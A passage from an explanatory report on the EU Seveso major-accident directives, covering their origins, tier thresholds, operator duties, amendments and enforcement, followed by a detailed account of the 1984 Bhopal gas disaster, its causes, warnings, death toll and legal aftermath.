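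Work on the directive began before Seveso. Talks had started after Flixborough, and Britain's advisory committee had already proposed the central mechanism. In the preamble, the Council referred only to accidents that had "already occurred in the Community" and named none. Seveso gave the existing work a name, made it more urgent and led to some additional provisions. It is impossible to know whether ten governments would have agreed without the accident.

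The clearest British contribution is the duty to notify the authorities about sites holding more than a threshold quantity of hazardous substances. Myers and his co-writers believe that the advisory committee's reports influenced the European directives. They are former HSE staff and may be inclined to credit their old organisation, but the chronology and the 1978 parliamentary answer support them. HSE officials were taking part in the European talks and knew that the directive had to be compatible with any British regulations based on the committee's first report.

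The 1982 text left out other British ideas, including a general licensing system and a duty to keep housing away from hazardous plants. The Robens committee had also worried about areas where several employers gradually built up a combined hazard. The directive addressed this only in part, by requiring a manufacturer to take account of its own installations less than 500 metres apart.

Seveso is the most likely source of the directive's rules on by-products, because the TCDD released there was a by-product. Manufacturers had to count by-products and residues as well as stored materials, and to describe what substances might turn into under foreseeable abnormal conditions. At Flixborough, by contrast, the cyclohexane that exploded was a known part of the process.

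The directive's emphasis on information also fits what went wrong at Seveso. It required a manufacturer to alert the authorities immediately after a major accident and to tell them which substances were involved as soon as it knew. The authorities then had to ensure that any necessary medium- and long-term measures were taken. Contaminated land is more likely to need such measures than a site destroyed by an explosion.

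The directive's rule on modifications reflects both Flixborough and Seveso. Before making a change that would significantly affect major-accident hazards, manufacturers had to review their precautions and, if the change affected what they had notified, inform the authorities. An earlier study by Otway and Amendola, quoted by De Marchi and colleagues, found that both plants had made changes that reduced safety and had not told the public authorities.

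The German and Dutch contributions are harder to identify. The German ordinance appeared a year after the Commission's proposal, so either could have influenced the other. The Dutch rules differed enough from the directive to need revision, so they were probably not its model.

### Adoption and application

The directive took effect on 8 July 1982, when the member states received notice of it, two weeks after its adoption, according to a catalogue entry for Council Directive 82/501/EEC. They then had until 8 January 1984 to pass the laws needed to comply. Some accounts wrongly give 1984 as the year the directive came into force.

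The Council gave existing plants more time. The directive did not have to apply to them until 8 January 1985, five weeks after gas escaped from the Bhopal plant. Even then, their owners could begin with a short declaration covering details such as the type of production and the substances involved. The full safety information was due by 8 July 1989, thirteen years after Seveso, and a member state could waive that duty unless its authority asked for the information. The Commission later took the Netherlands and Italy to the European Court of Justice for failing to comply properly with the directive.

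## What does the Seveso regime require, and how has it changed?

European lawmakers replaced the 1982 directive in 1996 and again in 2012, and the three laws are known as Seveso I, Seveso II and Seveso III. Member states have had to apply Seveso III, formally Directive 2012/18/EU, since 1 June 2015. The EU's online law database lists it as in force (EUR-Lex, 2012).

The European Union's current rules apply to a whole site and place most of the duties on its operator, the firm or person that runs or controls it. In 2022 they covered 11,059 sites, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). About 43 per cent were upper-tier. As well as chemical works, the sites included power generation and supply (15 per cent of the total) and fuel storage (11 per cent). The rules do not apply to military sites, radiation hazards, offshore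 oil and gas, most mining, or pipelines and goods trains outside the site.

### Adding up the inventory

The operator determines a site's tier by comparing the largest quantity of each dangerous substance likely to be there at any one time with the thresholds in Annex I to the directive. The annex sets thresholds for hazard categories, such as flammable gases, and separately for 48 named substances or groups of substances. If a substance falls under both lists, the named entry applies.

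Suppose a site holds up to 8 tonnes of chlorine and 20 tonnes of ammonia. Chlorine has a lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes and an upper-tier threshold of 25. For ammonia the figures are 50 and 200 tonnes. Neither substance reaches a threshold by itself, but the operator also has to divide each quantity by its threshold and add the results:

- Lower tier: 8/10 + 20/50 = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2
- Upper tier: 8/25 + 20/200 = 0.32 + 0.1 = 0.42

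A site falls into a tier if its total for that tier is 1 or more, so this is a lower-tier site. If the operator kept less than 6 tonnes of chlorine, the lower-tier total would fall below 1 and the site would leave the regime. This gives firms a reason to store less, but it also allows a site to stay just below the threshold with nearly the same hazard as a regulated site.

The operator does separate sums for dangers to health, for fire and explosion, and for dangers to the environment, so a substance that is only toxic is never added to one that is only flammable. The operator can leave out a quantity of 2 per cent of the threshold or less if it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

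### Would the rules have covered Bhopal and ICMESA?

MIC has a single threshold of 0.15 tonnes, and any site that reaches it is in the upper tier. The tank that leaked at Bhopal held roughly 40 tonnes, about 270 times as much. Even the strictest general category for toxic substances starts at 5 tonnes, so the drafters treated MIC as exceptionally dangerous. But the threshold does not limit how much a site may hold, and an operator in the EU may hold 40 tonnes of MIC if it can satisfy the authority that it has taken all necessary measures.

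It is harder to judge whether the regime would have covered ICMESA. A batch weighed less than seven tonnes, and none of its ingredients was toxic enough for that amount to bring the plant under the rules. Coverage would have depended on TCDD, which the plant did not store. Dioxins also have a single upper-tier threshold, of 1 kg, and the foreseeable products of a runaway reaction count towards it. Estimates of the TCDD released at Seveso range from about 2 kg to more than 34 kg, all above the threshold.

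Those estimates came after the accident, but an operator has to do the calculation in advance. ICMESA could have foreseen that an overheated batch would produce TCDD, but the amount was less obvious. One kilogram in five or six tonnes of mixture is about 170 to 200 parts per million, and someone would have had to work out whether a runaway reaction could reach that concentration.

Seveso III would probably have made ICMESA an upper-tier site. The company could not have avoided this by arguing that a runaway reaction was unlikely, because the rule assumes that control has failed. But the operator does the calculation and reports the result, and in 1976 the local authorities knew too little about the plant to notice if ICMESA had got it wrong.

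### From notification to inspection

Once a site reaches a threshold, its operator must notify the authority. The notification lists the dangerous substances, their quantities and physical form, and what the site does with them. It also describes the surroundings, including anything nearby that could cause a major accident or make one worse. For a new site, the operator must send the notification a reasonable time before construction or operation begins.

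The operator then writes a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out its aims, the responsibilities of its managers and a commitment to keep improving. The operator must review the policy at least every five years. Operators of upper-tier sites must put the policy into effect through a safety management system, a set of procedures for matters such as training, maintenance and changes to the plant. Operators of lower-tier sites may use simpler means.

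| Duty | Lower-tier site | Upper-tier site |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and prevention policy | Yes | Yes |
| Safety report | No | Yes, with a review at least every five years |
| Emergency plans under the directive | No | One for the site and one for the area outside |
| Information for the public | Basic facts, permanently available | Also safety advice, sent to people at risk at least every five years |
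| Longest standard gap between inspections | Three years | One year |

The main difference between the tiers is the safety report, which upper-tier operators must produce. It must show that the operator has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them, and that its equipment is designed, operated and maintained to be adequately safe and reliable. It must also give the authority enough information to decide what may be built nearby. The authority examines the report and sends its conclusions to the operator, who cannot start up a new site before receiving them.

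The directive prescribes almost no equipment and is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. Under this kind of regulation, an operator might write a plan and not follow it, so the directive requires the operator to prove, whenever an inspector asks, that it has taken all necessary measures. If those measures are seriously deficient, the member state must prohibit the use of the site or the part concerned. It may also do so if the operator submits a notification or safety report late.

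An operator must also review its documents and inform the authority before making a change that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. The authority must identify sites so close together that an accident at one could spread to another, and the operators of those sites must exchange information.

Upper-tier sites need two emergency plans. The operator writes one for the site, in consultation with its workers, including long-term contractors. Public authorities write the other for the surrounding area within two years of receiving the operator's information. The public concerned must have an early chance to comment on this external plan. Both plans must be tested at least every three years. The authority can waive the external plan if it gives reasons, usually that no accident could have effects outside the site.

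Member states must use land-use planning to control the siting of new plants, changes to existing ones, and new housing, public places and transport routes nearby. They must also maintain "appropriate safety distances" in the long term. The directive gives no figure in metres, so two countries can set different distances for identical tanks. Where homes already surround a plant, the directive requires additional technical measures so that the risk does not increase, but it does not require anyone to move.

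After a major accident, the operator must tell the authority what happened, which substances were involved and what it is doing about the effects. The authority investigates the technical and managerial causes. If the accident is serious enough, for example because it caused at least €2 million of damage on the site, the member state reports it to the Commission within a year. The reports go into a database that other countries' authorities can use. Member states can also report near misses that offer a useful lesson.

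### Revisions from 1987 to 2003

The first amendment followed Bhopal. MIC was already on the 1982 list, with a threshold of 1 tonne, so the original directive would have covered a tank like Bhopal's. In March 1987 the Council lowered the thresholds for MIC, to 150 kg, and for some other toxic substances, which extended the directive to sites with much smaller stocks than Bhopal's.

The second amendment followed a fire on 1 November 1986 in a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz at Schweizerhalle, near Basel in Switzerland. Water from the firefighters' hoses washed pesticides and other chemicals into the Rhine and killed around half a million fish. The warehouse only stored chemicals, while the 1982 directive had dealt mainly with production. In November 1988 the Council brought many more chemical stores under the rules.

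The same amendment strengthened Article 8, on informing the public. Authorities now had to give residents the information without waiting to be asked. The Sandoz fire helps explain why ministers returned to the directive so soon, but the argument over Article 8 had begun before the fire.

Seveso II, adopted on 9 December 1996, was a more thorough revision. It applied to whole sites instead of separate installations, and it introduced the prevention policy, the safety management system, the rules on neighbouring sites and the duty to consider major accidents in land-use planning. The Bhopal disaster twelve years earlier was one reason for the planning rules, because so many of its victims had lived close to the plant. The Council had asked the Commission for such rules in 1989.

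The rules on management came from a pattern across many accidents rather than from a single disaster. Member states had been reporting their major accidents to the Commission since the 1980s, including 26 between 1984 and 1988, and analysis of these reports found that failures of management or organisation were an underlying cause of most of the accidents.

Seveso II also took a long time to take effect at the sites. *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (Farmer, 2012) dates the proposal to January 1994. Member states had until February 1999 to comply. Sites already under the first directive had until February 2001 to produce their safety reports, and others had until February 2002.

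Three further accidents preceded the amendment of 2003:

- On 30 January 2000 a dam failed at a gold-processing plant near Baia Mare in Romania. About 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide escaped into rivers that flow into the Danube, killing fish in Hungary and beyond.
- On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede in the Netherlands and killed 23 people.
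- On 21 September 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse in France and killed 31.

The Commission proposed the amendment on 10 December 2001, less than twelve weeks after the Toulouse explosion. It must have begun work earlier, in response to the two accidents of 2000. It revised the proposal in September 2002.

The current directive still reflects the three accidents. It generally exempts mining but covers the chemical processing of minerals and the ponds and dams that hold dangerous waste from it, as at Baia Mare. Some less hazardous explosives, a class that includes many fireworks, have a lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes in their original packaging and 10 tonnes once unpacked or repacked. The lower-tier threshold for ordinary fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate is 1,250 tonnes, but it is 10 tonnes for rejected material of the kind stored at Toulouse.

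The Sandoz fire and the Baia Mare spill killed no one directly, yet both led to wider rules. They suggest that regulation can follow accidents without mass casualties, though they are weaker evidence than Seveso because adding a type of site to an existing directive is much easier than persuading governments to accept a directive in the first place. Both accidents also polluted rivers that carried the chemicals into other countries, which may have mattered as much as the severity of the harm.

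### The revision of 2012

The EU adopted Seveso III mainly because it had changed how it classifies chemicals. Seveso II defined many of its thresholds by categories from older laws, such as "very toxic" and "toxic". A 2008 regulation replaced these with a new system based on an international standard, and the old categories were due to expire on 1 June 2015. Seveso III uses the new categories and applies from the same day.

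The old and new categories did not match exactly, so some sites could enter or leave the regime without changing what they held. The European Parliament's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* (2012) describes the final text as the outcome of technical work and "extensive and intensive negotiations".

One amendment was needed before 2015. From February 2014, heavy fuel oil counted as a petroleum product, with thresholds of 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes. It would otherwise have been classed as highly toxic to aquatic life, with thresholds of only 100 and 200 tonnes. The change limited the number of fuel oil sites that the rules covered.

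The second reason for Seveso III was public-access law. The EU had joined the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 international agreement on environmental information, public participation and access to the courts, and had passed general directives to carry it out. Seveso III applies these rules to hazardous sites. Every site's basic details, including the date of its last inspection, must be permanently available online. Anyone can ask for an upper-tier site's safety report and inventory, and can seek a review if refused. People who might be affected have a say in decisions on new sites and on building nearby.

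This reversed the "need to know" principle of the 1982 directive. Authorities can still withhold parts of a report for reasons such as commercial confidentiality or public security, but must now justify doing so. The operator then supplies a version without those parts.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1994)4* (1994) records that a 1991 directive amended Seveso I. This smaller change, also unrelated to accidents, was meant to standardise the reports that governments send to Brussels on environmental law.

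### Enforcement against member states

If a member state fails to turn a directive into national law or to apply it, the Commission can send a letter of formal notice and then a reasoned opinion setting out the breach, and can finally take the state to the European Court of Justice. The Commission took the Netherlands and Italy to court over Seveso I.

The Dutch government was late partly because it already had its own detailed laws. Successive ministers also wanted the new rules to fit a wider programme of environmental law, and employers resisted stricter duties on safety reports and public information. By early 1986 the Commission had sent a letter of formal notice. Environmental groups and worker representatives on Dutch advisory councils had raised most of the objections that the Commission later took to court.

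Gulmann (1992), advising the European Court of Justice in *Opinion of Advocate General Gulmann delivered on 17 March 1992*, noted that the later amendments had affected only one of the disputed provisions, the first paragraph of Article 8. He agreed with the Commission on some points but doubted that a ruling would make much practical difference. In its judgment of 20 May 1992, *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands*, the Court accepted some of the looser Dutch wording but found that the Netherlands had failed to comply, above all on public access to information.

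Italy's failure was more serious. In 1979 its government had urged other countries to adopt the directive quickly. By 1987 some 350 Italian plants came under it, but the authorities had sent the Commission no safety reports. Residents near chemical plants in the north, in Apulia and in Sicily had been protesting about pollution and accidents, and some took their complaints to the European Parliament. In 1991 petitioners from Priolo in Sicily cited the directive's article on emergency plans. Enrico Falqui, an Italian Green member of the Parliament, connected several of the local disputes and asked the Commission whether Italy was complying.

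Italy should have had the laws needed to comply with the original Seveso directive in place by January 1984. The Commission sent Italy a formal notice in 1991 and a reasoned opinion in 1993, and went to court in 1997. The European Court of Justice ruled against Italy over emergency plans on 17 June 1999, in *Commission of the European Communities v Italian Republic* (1999). By then, Seveso II had already replaced the directive that Italy had broken.

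Similar problems continued under Seveso II. In July 2003 the European Commission (2003) formally asked the Netherlands, Ireland and Italy to correct their national laws. Five years later Italy was back in court because it had still not completed its emergency plans (European Commission, *Commission brings Italy to Court for lack of hazardous accidents emergency plans*, 2008).

When the European Commission reported in September 2025, six cases were open over incorrect implementation of Seveso III in national law. The Commission had opened a case against Portugal in 2024 with a letter (*December infringements package*) and another against Romania (*March infringements package*). It had also sent Spain a reasoned opinion (*June infringements package*). Austria's case dates from 2020, and the Commission sent it a further letter (*February infringements package*).

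These disputes are about the text of national laws. The Commission learns what happens at the sites mainly from reports that governments write about themselves every four years.

### The Commission's position in 2025 and 2026

The reports for 2019 to 2022 show good compliance with the requirements for documents, but weaker compliance with those for tests and inspections. About 96 per cent of upper-tier sites had an external emergency plan or permission to do without one. But in 2022, authorities had not tested 21 per cent of the plans within the previous three years. Governments mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, though some also cited a lack of staff or money. An untested plan may rely on people who cannot be reached, just as the public health officer was unavailable on the day of the Seveso accident.

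The share of lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years rose from 65 to 86 per cent, while the share of upper-tier sites inspected every year fell from 69 to 65 per cent. The fall is not necessarily a breach, because an authority may set longer intervals after a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Nine member states prohibited the operation of 67 sites, 0.6 per cent of the total, because their safety measures were seriously deficient. These figures are not enough to determine whether the other sites were safe or whether some authorities were reluctant to close them.

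The European Commission concludes that member states are applying the directive well overall and proposes no amendment. It plans to press for better compliance, simplify reporting and share more lessons from accidents. Its new concerns include floods and storms that set off chemical accidents, hostile acts linked to Russia's war on Ukraine, and the growing use of hydrogen and batteries. Annex I already lists hydrogen, with thresholds of 5 and 50 tonnes, but has no entry for batteries.

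The Commission took much the same position in July 2026, on the fiftieth anniversary of the Seveso accident. According to The Brussels Times, it promised to work with governments, industry and others to keep the rules "fit for purpose", and cited the 2019 Lubrizol fire in Rouen and the 2021 explosion at Leverkusen in Germany as signs that risks remained. Magenta (2026) reports the same statement in *Seveso, 50 years on* but judges that Europe has still not learnt the lesson. Neither article mentions a proposal to change the directive.

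The directive requires the Commission to review how the rules are working every four years. The first two reviews were due in September 2020 and September 2024, and the Commission published each about a year late. The next is due in September 2028.

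## What happened at Bhopal, and which warnings came before it?

The American company Union Carbide set up its Bhopal plant in 1969 through a subsidiary, Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL). According to the United Nations University, the plant was originally meant to formulate pesticides by mixing ingredients made elsewhere. It later produced the insecticide Sevin, and in 1980 UCIL began making the MIC for it on site instead of bringing the chemical in by lorry or rail.

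### Why the plant stored MIC

MIC was an intermediate. One unit of the plant made it by reacting phosgene, a poisonous gas, with methylamine, and a second unit reacted it with naphthol to make Sevin. Storing MIC allowed one unit to run while the other was idle, but the chemistry did not require a large stock. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) concludes that UCIL should not have stored an intermediate in such quantities.

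UCIL could also have made Sevin from the same raw materials without MIC, by reacting the phosgene with the naphthol first and adding the methylamine last. The intermediate in that process is less toxic than MIC, but the ministry notes that the process costs more. It would still have needed phosgene, so it would have reduced the hazard without removing it.

By the early 1980s newer insecticides were taking Sevin's market, and the plant was losing $4 million a year. Union Carbide first decided to close it, but the Indian government wanted to keep the jobs. After negotiations the company kept the plant open and cut its costs drastically. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, describes "savage cuts in staffing, maintenance and training" under a 1983 programme. The MIC unit stopped production in October 1984, leaving about 41 tonnes of MIC in tank 610 and 15 in another tank. Macleod thinks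 local managers underestimated the danger of this stock once production had ended.

### The night of 2 to 3 December 1984

MIC boils at 39°C, and its vapour is heavier than air. MIC reacts with water to form methylamine and carbon dioxide, giving off heat, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

Union Carbide's own investigation, condensed in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), estimated that between 450 and 900 kg of water entered tank 610. In the first step of the reaction, a kilogram of water uses up about three kilograms of MIC, so the water could have consumed less than 3 tonnes this way. But heat from this step started a second reaction, in which MIC molecules join in threes to form a solid called trimer. This second reaction gives off a great deal of heat and needs no more water.

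Iron speeds up the formation of trimer, and the contents of tank 610 were unusually likely to produce iron because they included too much chloroform. In October UCIL had run its distillation column too hot, which sent chloroform into the tank along with the MIC. Union Carbide estimated that the tank held 700 to 1,400 kg of chloroform, at least three times what its specification allowed. As the tank heated up, the chloroform broke down into chloride, which corroded the steel and released iron.

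At 10.20 p.m. the pressure in the tank was 1.1 bar, just above atmospheric pressure. The shift changed at 10.45, and by 11 p.m. the reading was 1.7 bar. That was within the normal range, so the new operator saw no problem. He may not have known that the pressure had risen by half in forty minutes. At about the same time, someone reported an MIC leak in the process area.

By 12.15 a.m. the pressure had reached 3.1 bar, and it soon passed the gauge's maximum of 4.8 bar. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* describes heat radiating from the tank, rumbling inside it and a screeching noise from the safety valve. The valve stayed open for about two hours. Union Carbide calculated that the pressure must have averaged more than 13 bar for the tank to empty in that time, over three times the valve's opening pressure. The temperature passed 200°C. The tank did not burst,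 but about 40 tonnes of MIC escaped through the vent.

A layer of warmer air above the city kept the gas near the ground, and a light wind carried it south-east over the shanty settlements beside the plant. Many people died in their sleep. Others ran out of their homes into the cloud and breathed in more gas.

### Could the safeguards have contained the release?

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
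|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC at about 0°C | Off since June; the MIC was at 15 to 20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Alert operators at 11°C | Disconnected |
| Spare tank | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | Empty or nearly empty, but not used |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since October |
| Flare | Burn gas that the scrubber had not destroyed | Out of action, with a pipe missing |
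| Water spray | Treat a spill near the ground | Working |
| Siren | Warn workers and residents | Working, but residents heard it about two hours late |

Refrigeration might have prevented the release. By the usual rule of thumb for reaction rates, MIC at 15 to 20°C would react three to four times as fast as MIC at 0°C. Macleod thinks cooling and reliable temperature gauges might have given the operators time to stop the reaction. Union Carbide's similar plant at Institute, West Virginia, always kept its MIC at or below 5°C. At Bhopal, UCIL had disconnected the temperature alarm because, without refrigeration, it would have rung constantly.

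The spare tank could have helped if the operators had acted early. Each tank could hold about 50 tonnes, and UCIL was supposed to keep them no more than half full. Moving half the contents of tank 610 into the spare would have brought both tanks below that limit. But once tank 610 was rumbling, there was little time to move anything.

A supervisor switched on the scrubber's pumps after the pressure had risen sharply. The flow meter showed no flow, but the caustic soda was warm the next morning, so it had probably neutralised some of the gas. Macleod believes that a scrubber in continuous operation would have made the release less severe. The French ministry reports that, even in good condition, the scrubber would have been too small for a release of this size.

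Macleod also thinks a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm, or possibly prevented it. This may be too optimistic, because the flare was mainly meant to burn waste gas from the carbon monoxide unit, and tank 610 released 40 tonnes of MIC in about two hours.

The water spray could not have reached the gas where it escaped. According to the French ministry, the spray reached a height of about 10 metres, and the gas came out at about 40 metres.

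The first gas alarm inside the plant sounded at 1 a.m. according to the company, and at 12.30 according to the ministry. The public siren sounded at around 2.30, when nearly all of the gas had escaped. An earlier siren would have saved more people if they had known what to do. Macleod thinks many might have survived by staying indoors with a wet cloth over the nose and mouth, but the area had no emergency plan and nobody had told residents about the hazard.

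Several of the many safeguards Union Carbide listed depended on the same equipment. Bloch points out in *Rethinking Bhopal* that a single circulation pump served both the refrigeration and the pipe to the spare tank, and that the temperature alarm was useful only while the refrigeration worked. MIC pumps at Bhopal failed several times a year. Using a 2001 method that counts only independent safeguards, Bloch estimates that a plant like this would have a runaway reaction about once in ten years. He admits that such an analysis benefits from hindsight.

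### How did the water get in?

Investigators never established how the water entered the tank. The French ministry reports that the Indian government kept outside investigators away from the site and from key witnesses, so some interviews took place more than a year later. Ron Van Mynen, the company's chief investigator, complained about the same restrictions when he presented the company's findings in March 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*.

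The most widely accepted explanation is that the water came from workers washing out pipes on 1 or 2 December. They should first have sealed off the section with a solid metal plate called a slip blind, but they did not. Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) describes how a blocked overflow could have forced water back through a leaking valve and into the vent pipes, which led to tank 610.

According to Macleod, the Indian government's scientific inquiry, *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), gives this explanation. The strongest evidence for it is that tank 610 had not been holding its nitrogen pressure. A faulty valve that let nitrogen out could also have let water in.

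Union Carbide's experts objected that the water would have had to climb 7 metres and travel about 150 metres past valves that were normally closed. Investigators drilled into the vent pipe at its lowest point two months later and found no water. They also tested some of the valves more than a year after the accident and found them tight. Macleod replies that nobody knows which valves were open that night, and that the hot gas could have driven the water out of the pipe.

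Union Carbide gradually came to favour sabotage as the explanation. Its report of March 1985 said only that someone could have added water through the nitrogen line, by accident or on purpose. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, declined to accuse anyone of malice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. In 1988 the consultant Ashok Kalelkar argued, in a paper the company had commissioned, that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a hose, intending to spoil a batch of MIC. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* notes that Kalelkar, whom the company presented as independent, had belonged to its original investigation team.

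The evidence for sabotage is circumstantial and includes a missing pressure gauge, a running hose and altered log sheets. All the workers on shift that night disputed that sabotage was the cause. In the newspaper report *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, two of the plant's managers favour sabotage because they can find no other explanation, while a third, Mukund, says there is "no direct evidence". A lawyer for UCIL's former production manager later argued in the Bhopal district court that the disaster was sabotage, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*.

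*The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024), a later study of the plant's maintenance, offers another explanation for the hose and the missing gauge. It traces both to a decision to save money on pipes. Union Carbide's design standard required stainless steel for all equipment in contact with MIC, because rust turns MIC into trimer. UCIL built the vent pipes from cheaper carbon steel and relied on a constant flow of nitrogen to keep out air and prevent rust.

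The pumps that moved MIC to the Sevin unit then proved unreliable, so operators began using nitrogen pressure to move it instead. To do this, they closed the vent valves, which cut off the nitrogen to the vent pipes. The pipes rusted and filled with trimer, and workers regularly flushed them with water. Bloch explains that they connected the hoses by unscrewing pressure gauges and fitting adapters in their place.

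Someone trying to clean the valve on tank 610 would therefore have left much the same traces as Kalelkar's saboteur. Bloch and Vaughen cannot prove that anyone did so, but their account explains the physical evidence without a motive or an attacker. They also quote the scientific inquiry's finding that cleaning the pipes with water was routine and that staff did not appreciate the danger.

Macleod considers two further possibilities. Water and other contaminants may have seeped in over several weeks, or a worker may have connected a water hose to the tank, thinking it carried nitrogen. The company thought a mix-up unlikely because the connections had different colours and sizes. Macleod answers that 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars despite similar precautions.

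### How many people died?

Estimates of the deaths range from about 1,700, the first count, to 25,000. IChemE's *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway* gives a minimum of 2,153. The state government of Madhya Pradesh has confirmed 3,787 deaths and describes 2,259 of them as immediate. The National Research Council reports close to 3,800 immediate deaths, so it appears to have mistaken the state's total for the immediate deaths. The French ministry puts the other estimates at 5,000 to 25,000. Surf Wiki's *Bhopal disaster* reports claims of more than 16,000.

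These figures cover different periods. A count of bodies in the first days leaves out people who died of lung damage years later. Counting those later deaths requires deciding which ones the gas caused, which is hard in a poor population that already had high rates of disease. Researchers lost track of most of the people they were monitoring because so many moved away. Claimants needed evidence of death or injury to receive compensation, and poor families often struggled to provide it, so the number of successful claims probably understates the deaths and injuries.

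Estimates of the number injured range from 200,000 to 800,000. Surf Wiki gives 558,125, and the state's total is also above half a million. These totals include both people who recovered and people with severe, lasting damage to their lungs or eyes. The evidence of lasting harm is strong for breathing problems and eye disease, which the National Research Council found in studies up to 25 years after the accident. The studies it reviewed also reported more miscarriages and newborn deaths.

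### The warnings

The Bhopal plant had injured people for years before the disaster, whereas neighbours at Seveso had complained mainly about smells. The French ministry lists a fire in December 1978 that hurt two people, and a phosgene leak on 26 December 1981 that killed a worker. In January 1982 a methyl isocyanate (MIC) leak poisoned about 20 employees, and in February phosgene poisoned 25. MIC badly burned a technician in August, and in October a leak reached people living nearby. Another person died after inhaling gas in January 1984.

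The ministry compiled this list three decades later, and some of the dates are uncertain. Macleod writes that a worker, Ashraf Mohammed Khan, died after an accident in 1982, but this is probably the death of December 1981. His family was still disputing the compensation when his three-year-old son died in the 1984 disaster. The plant's managers knew about these accidents. The union complained about safety, but Macleod reports that the company fired the leaders who had complained and did not deal with their concerns.

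In May 1982 a team from Union Carbide's technical centre in South Charleston, West Virginia, surveyed the plant and warned the parent company that it had found corroded pipes, too few pressure indicators, poorly qualified staff, and leaks of MIC and phosgene. According to Macleod, Union Carbide did not follow up the team's recommendations. There was already a plan to shut down the refrigeration, and the French ministry says the engineers did not oppose it.

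The public warning came from Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist. He wrote about the danger in his small weekly newspaper, *Rapat*, in 1982 and in the Hindi daily *Jansatta* in June 1984. Macleod says nobody acted on Keswani's articles.

The evidence of official concern is less specific. The National Research Council quotes an earlier study by Broughton, who found that the local government knew about some of the plant's safety problems but was reluctant to enforce stricter standards because it feared losing a large employer. The Robens committee had described similar pressure on British councils in 1972. The National Research Council names no official and gives no date, so its account doesn't show who knew about which problems.

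On 11 September 1984, less than three months before the disaster, Union Carbide's management received a safety survey of the plant at Institute. The company had used that plant's blueprints for Bhopal. Bloch reports that the survey described how cooling water could leak from a condenser into the MIC storage tanks and start a runaway reaction. It also noted that water had got in this way before, with less serious results.

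The survey's warning about the effect of water on stored MIC applied equally to both plants, though the survey did not predict exactly what happened at Bhopal. Distillation there had stopped in October, and none of the main explanations involves a leaking condenser. S. Varadarajan, who led India's scientific inquiry, said that the safety manuals his team found at Bhopal did not mention the danger of water in stored MIC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. Union Carbide's designers clearly knew about the danger, since they had avoided water as a coolant for the tanks in case of a leak.

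The last warning was that operators could not pressurise tank 610 with nitrogen. The scientific inquiry concluded that they could not do so at any time after 22 October, and the company's own timetable records failed attempts on 30 November and 1 December. This is one of the best-supported warnings because the two investigations agree on it, though they disagreed about much else. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, an article published by campaigners, argues that on 1 December UCIL could still have prevented the disaster. Operators may have treated the problem as an obstacle to production, because they needed the pressure to move MIC to the Sevin unit.

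### The settlement, the criminal case and the waste

In February 1989 Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million to the Indian government, acting for the victims. Divided among the half a million people in the state's count, that would be less than $1,000 each. Families received about 100,000 rupees for a certified death, which Macleod puts at around five years' wages. She criticises the settlement because it undercounted the dead and injured and included no money to clean up the site. Some claims were still open in 2004, when India's Supreme Court ordered the release of the remaining money.

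The settlement also suspended all criminal charges. After an election in 1989, the new government of V. P. Singh challenged the agreement and reinstated the cases, according to the United Nations University. In 1996 the Supreme Court reduced the main charge to causing death by negligence, which carried a maximum sentence of two years.

On 7 June 2010, a Bhopal court convicted eight former UCIL executives, one of whom had already died. It sentenced the other seven to two years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees each, about $2,100, then released them on bail while they appealed. The judgment is titled *State of MP Vs. Warren Anderson & others*, but Anderson never stood trial, and the court described him as on the run. BTW Media still lists the outcome of some of the appeals as unknown.

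The site returned to the state government in 1998, when a later owner of the Indian company gave up its lease. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide itself in 2001. Some of the contamination dates from before the disaster, when the plant's waste water polluted the soil. In 1999 the soil still contained mercury and other metals, and nearby wells contained chlorinated solvents. The French ministry reports that there are nearly 5,000 tonnes of toxic waste on and around the site, and that removing it would cost an estimated $500 million.

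Campaigners opposed plans to remove only the waste already in containers. Macleod came to agree with them, fearing that people would lose interest in the polluted land once the containers were gone. In January 2025 the state nevertheless sent about 337 tonnes of packed waste, about 7 per cent of the ministry's total, to an incinerator at Pithampur, elsewhere in Madhya Pradesh. The incinerator finished burning it in mid-2025. BTW Media says it is unknown whether the ash and the other contaminated material have reached safe final disposal.

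## What did India change after Bhopal?

Before December 1984, Indian law did not require a chemical company to tell its neighbours about the dangers of its plant, or require anyone to plan for a toxic release. The main safety law, the Factories Act of 1948, protected workers inside registered factories. In the twelve years after the Bhopal disaster, Parliament passed two new Acts and amended the Factories Act, the central government wrote two sets of rules on chemical accidents, and the Supreme Court changed the law on compensation.

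### New powers over hazardous plants

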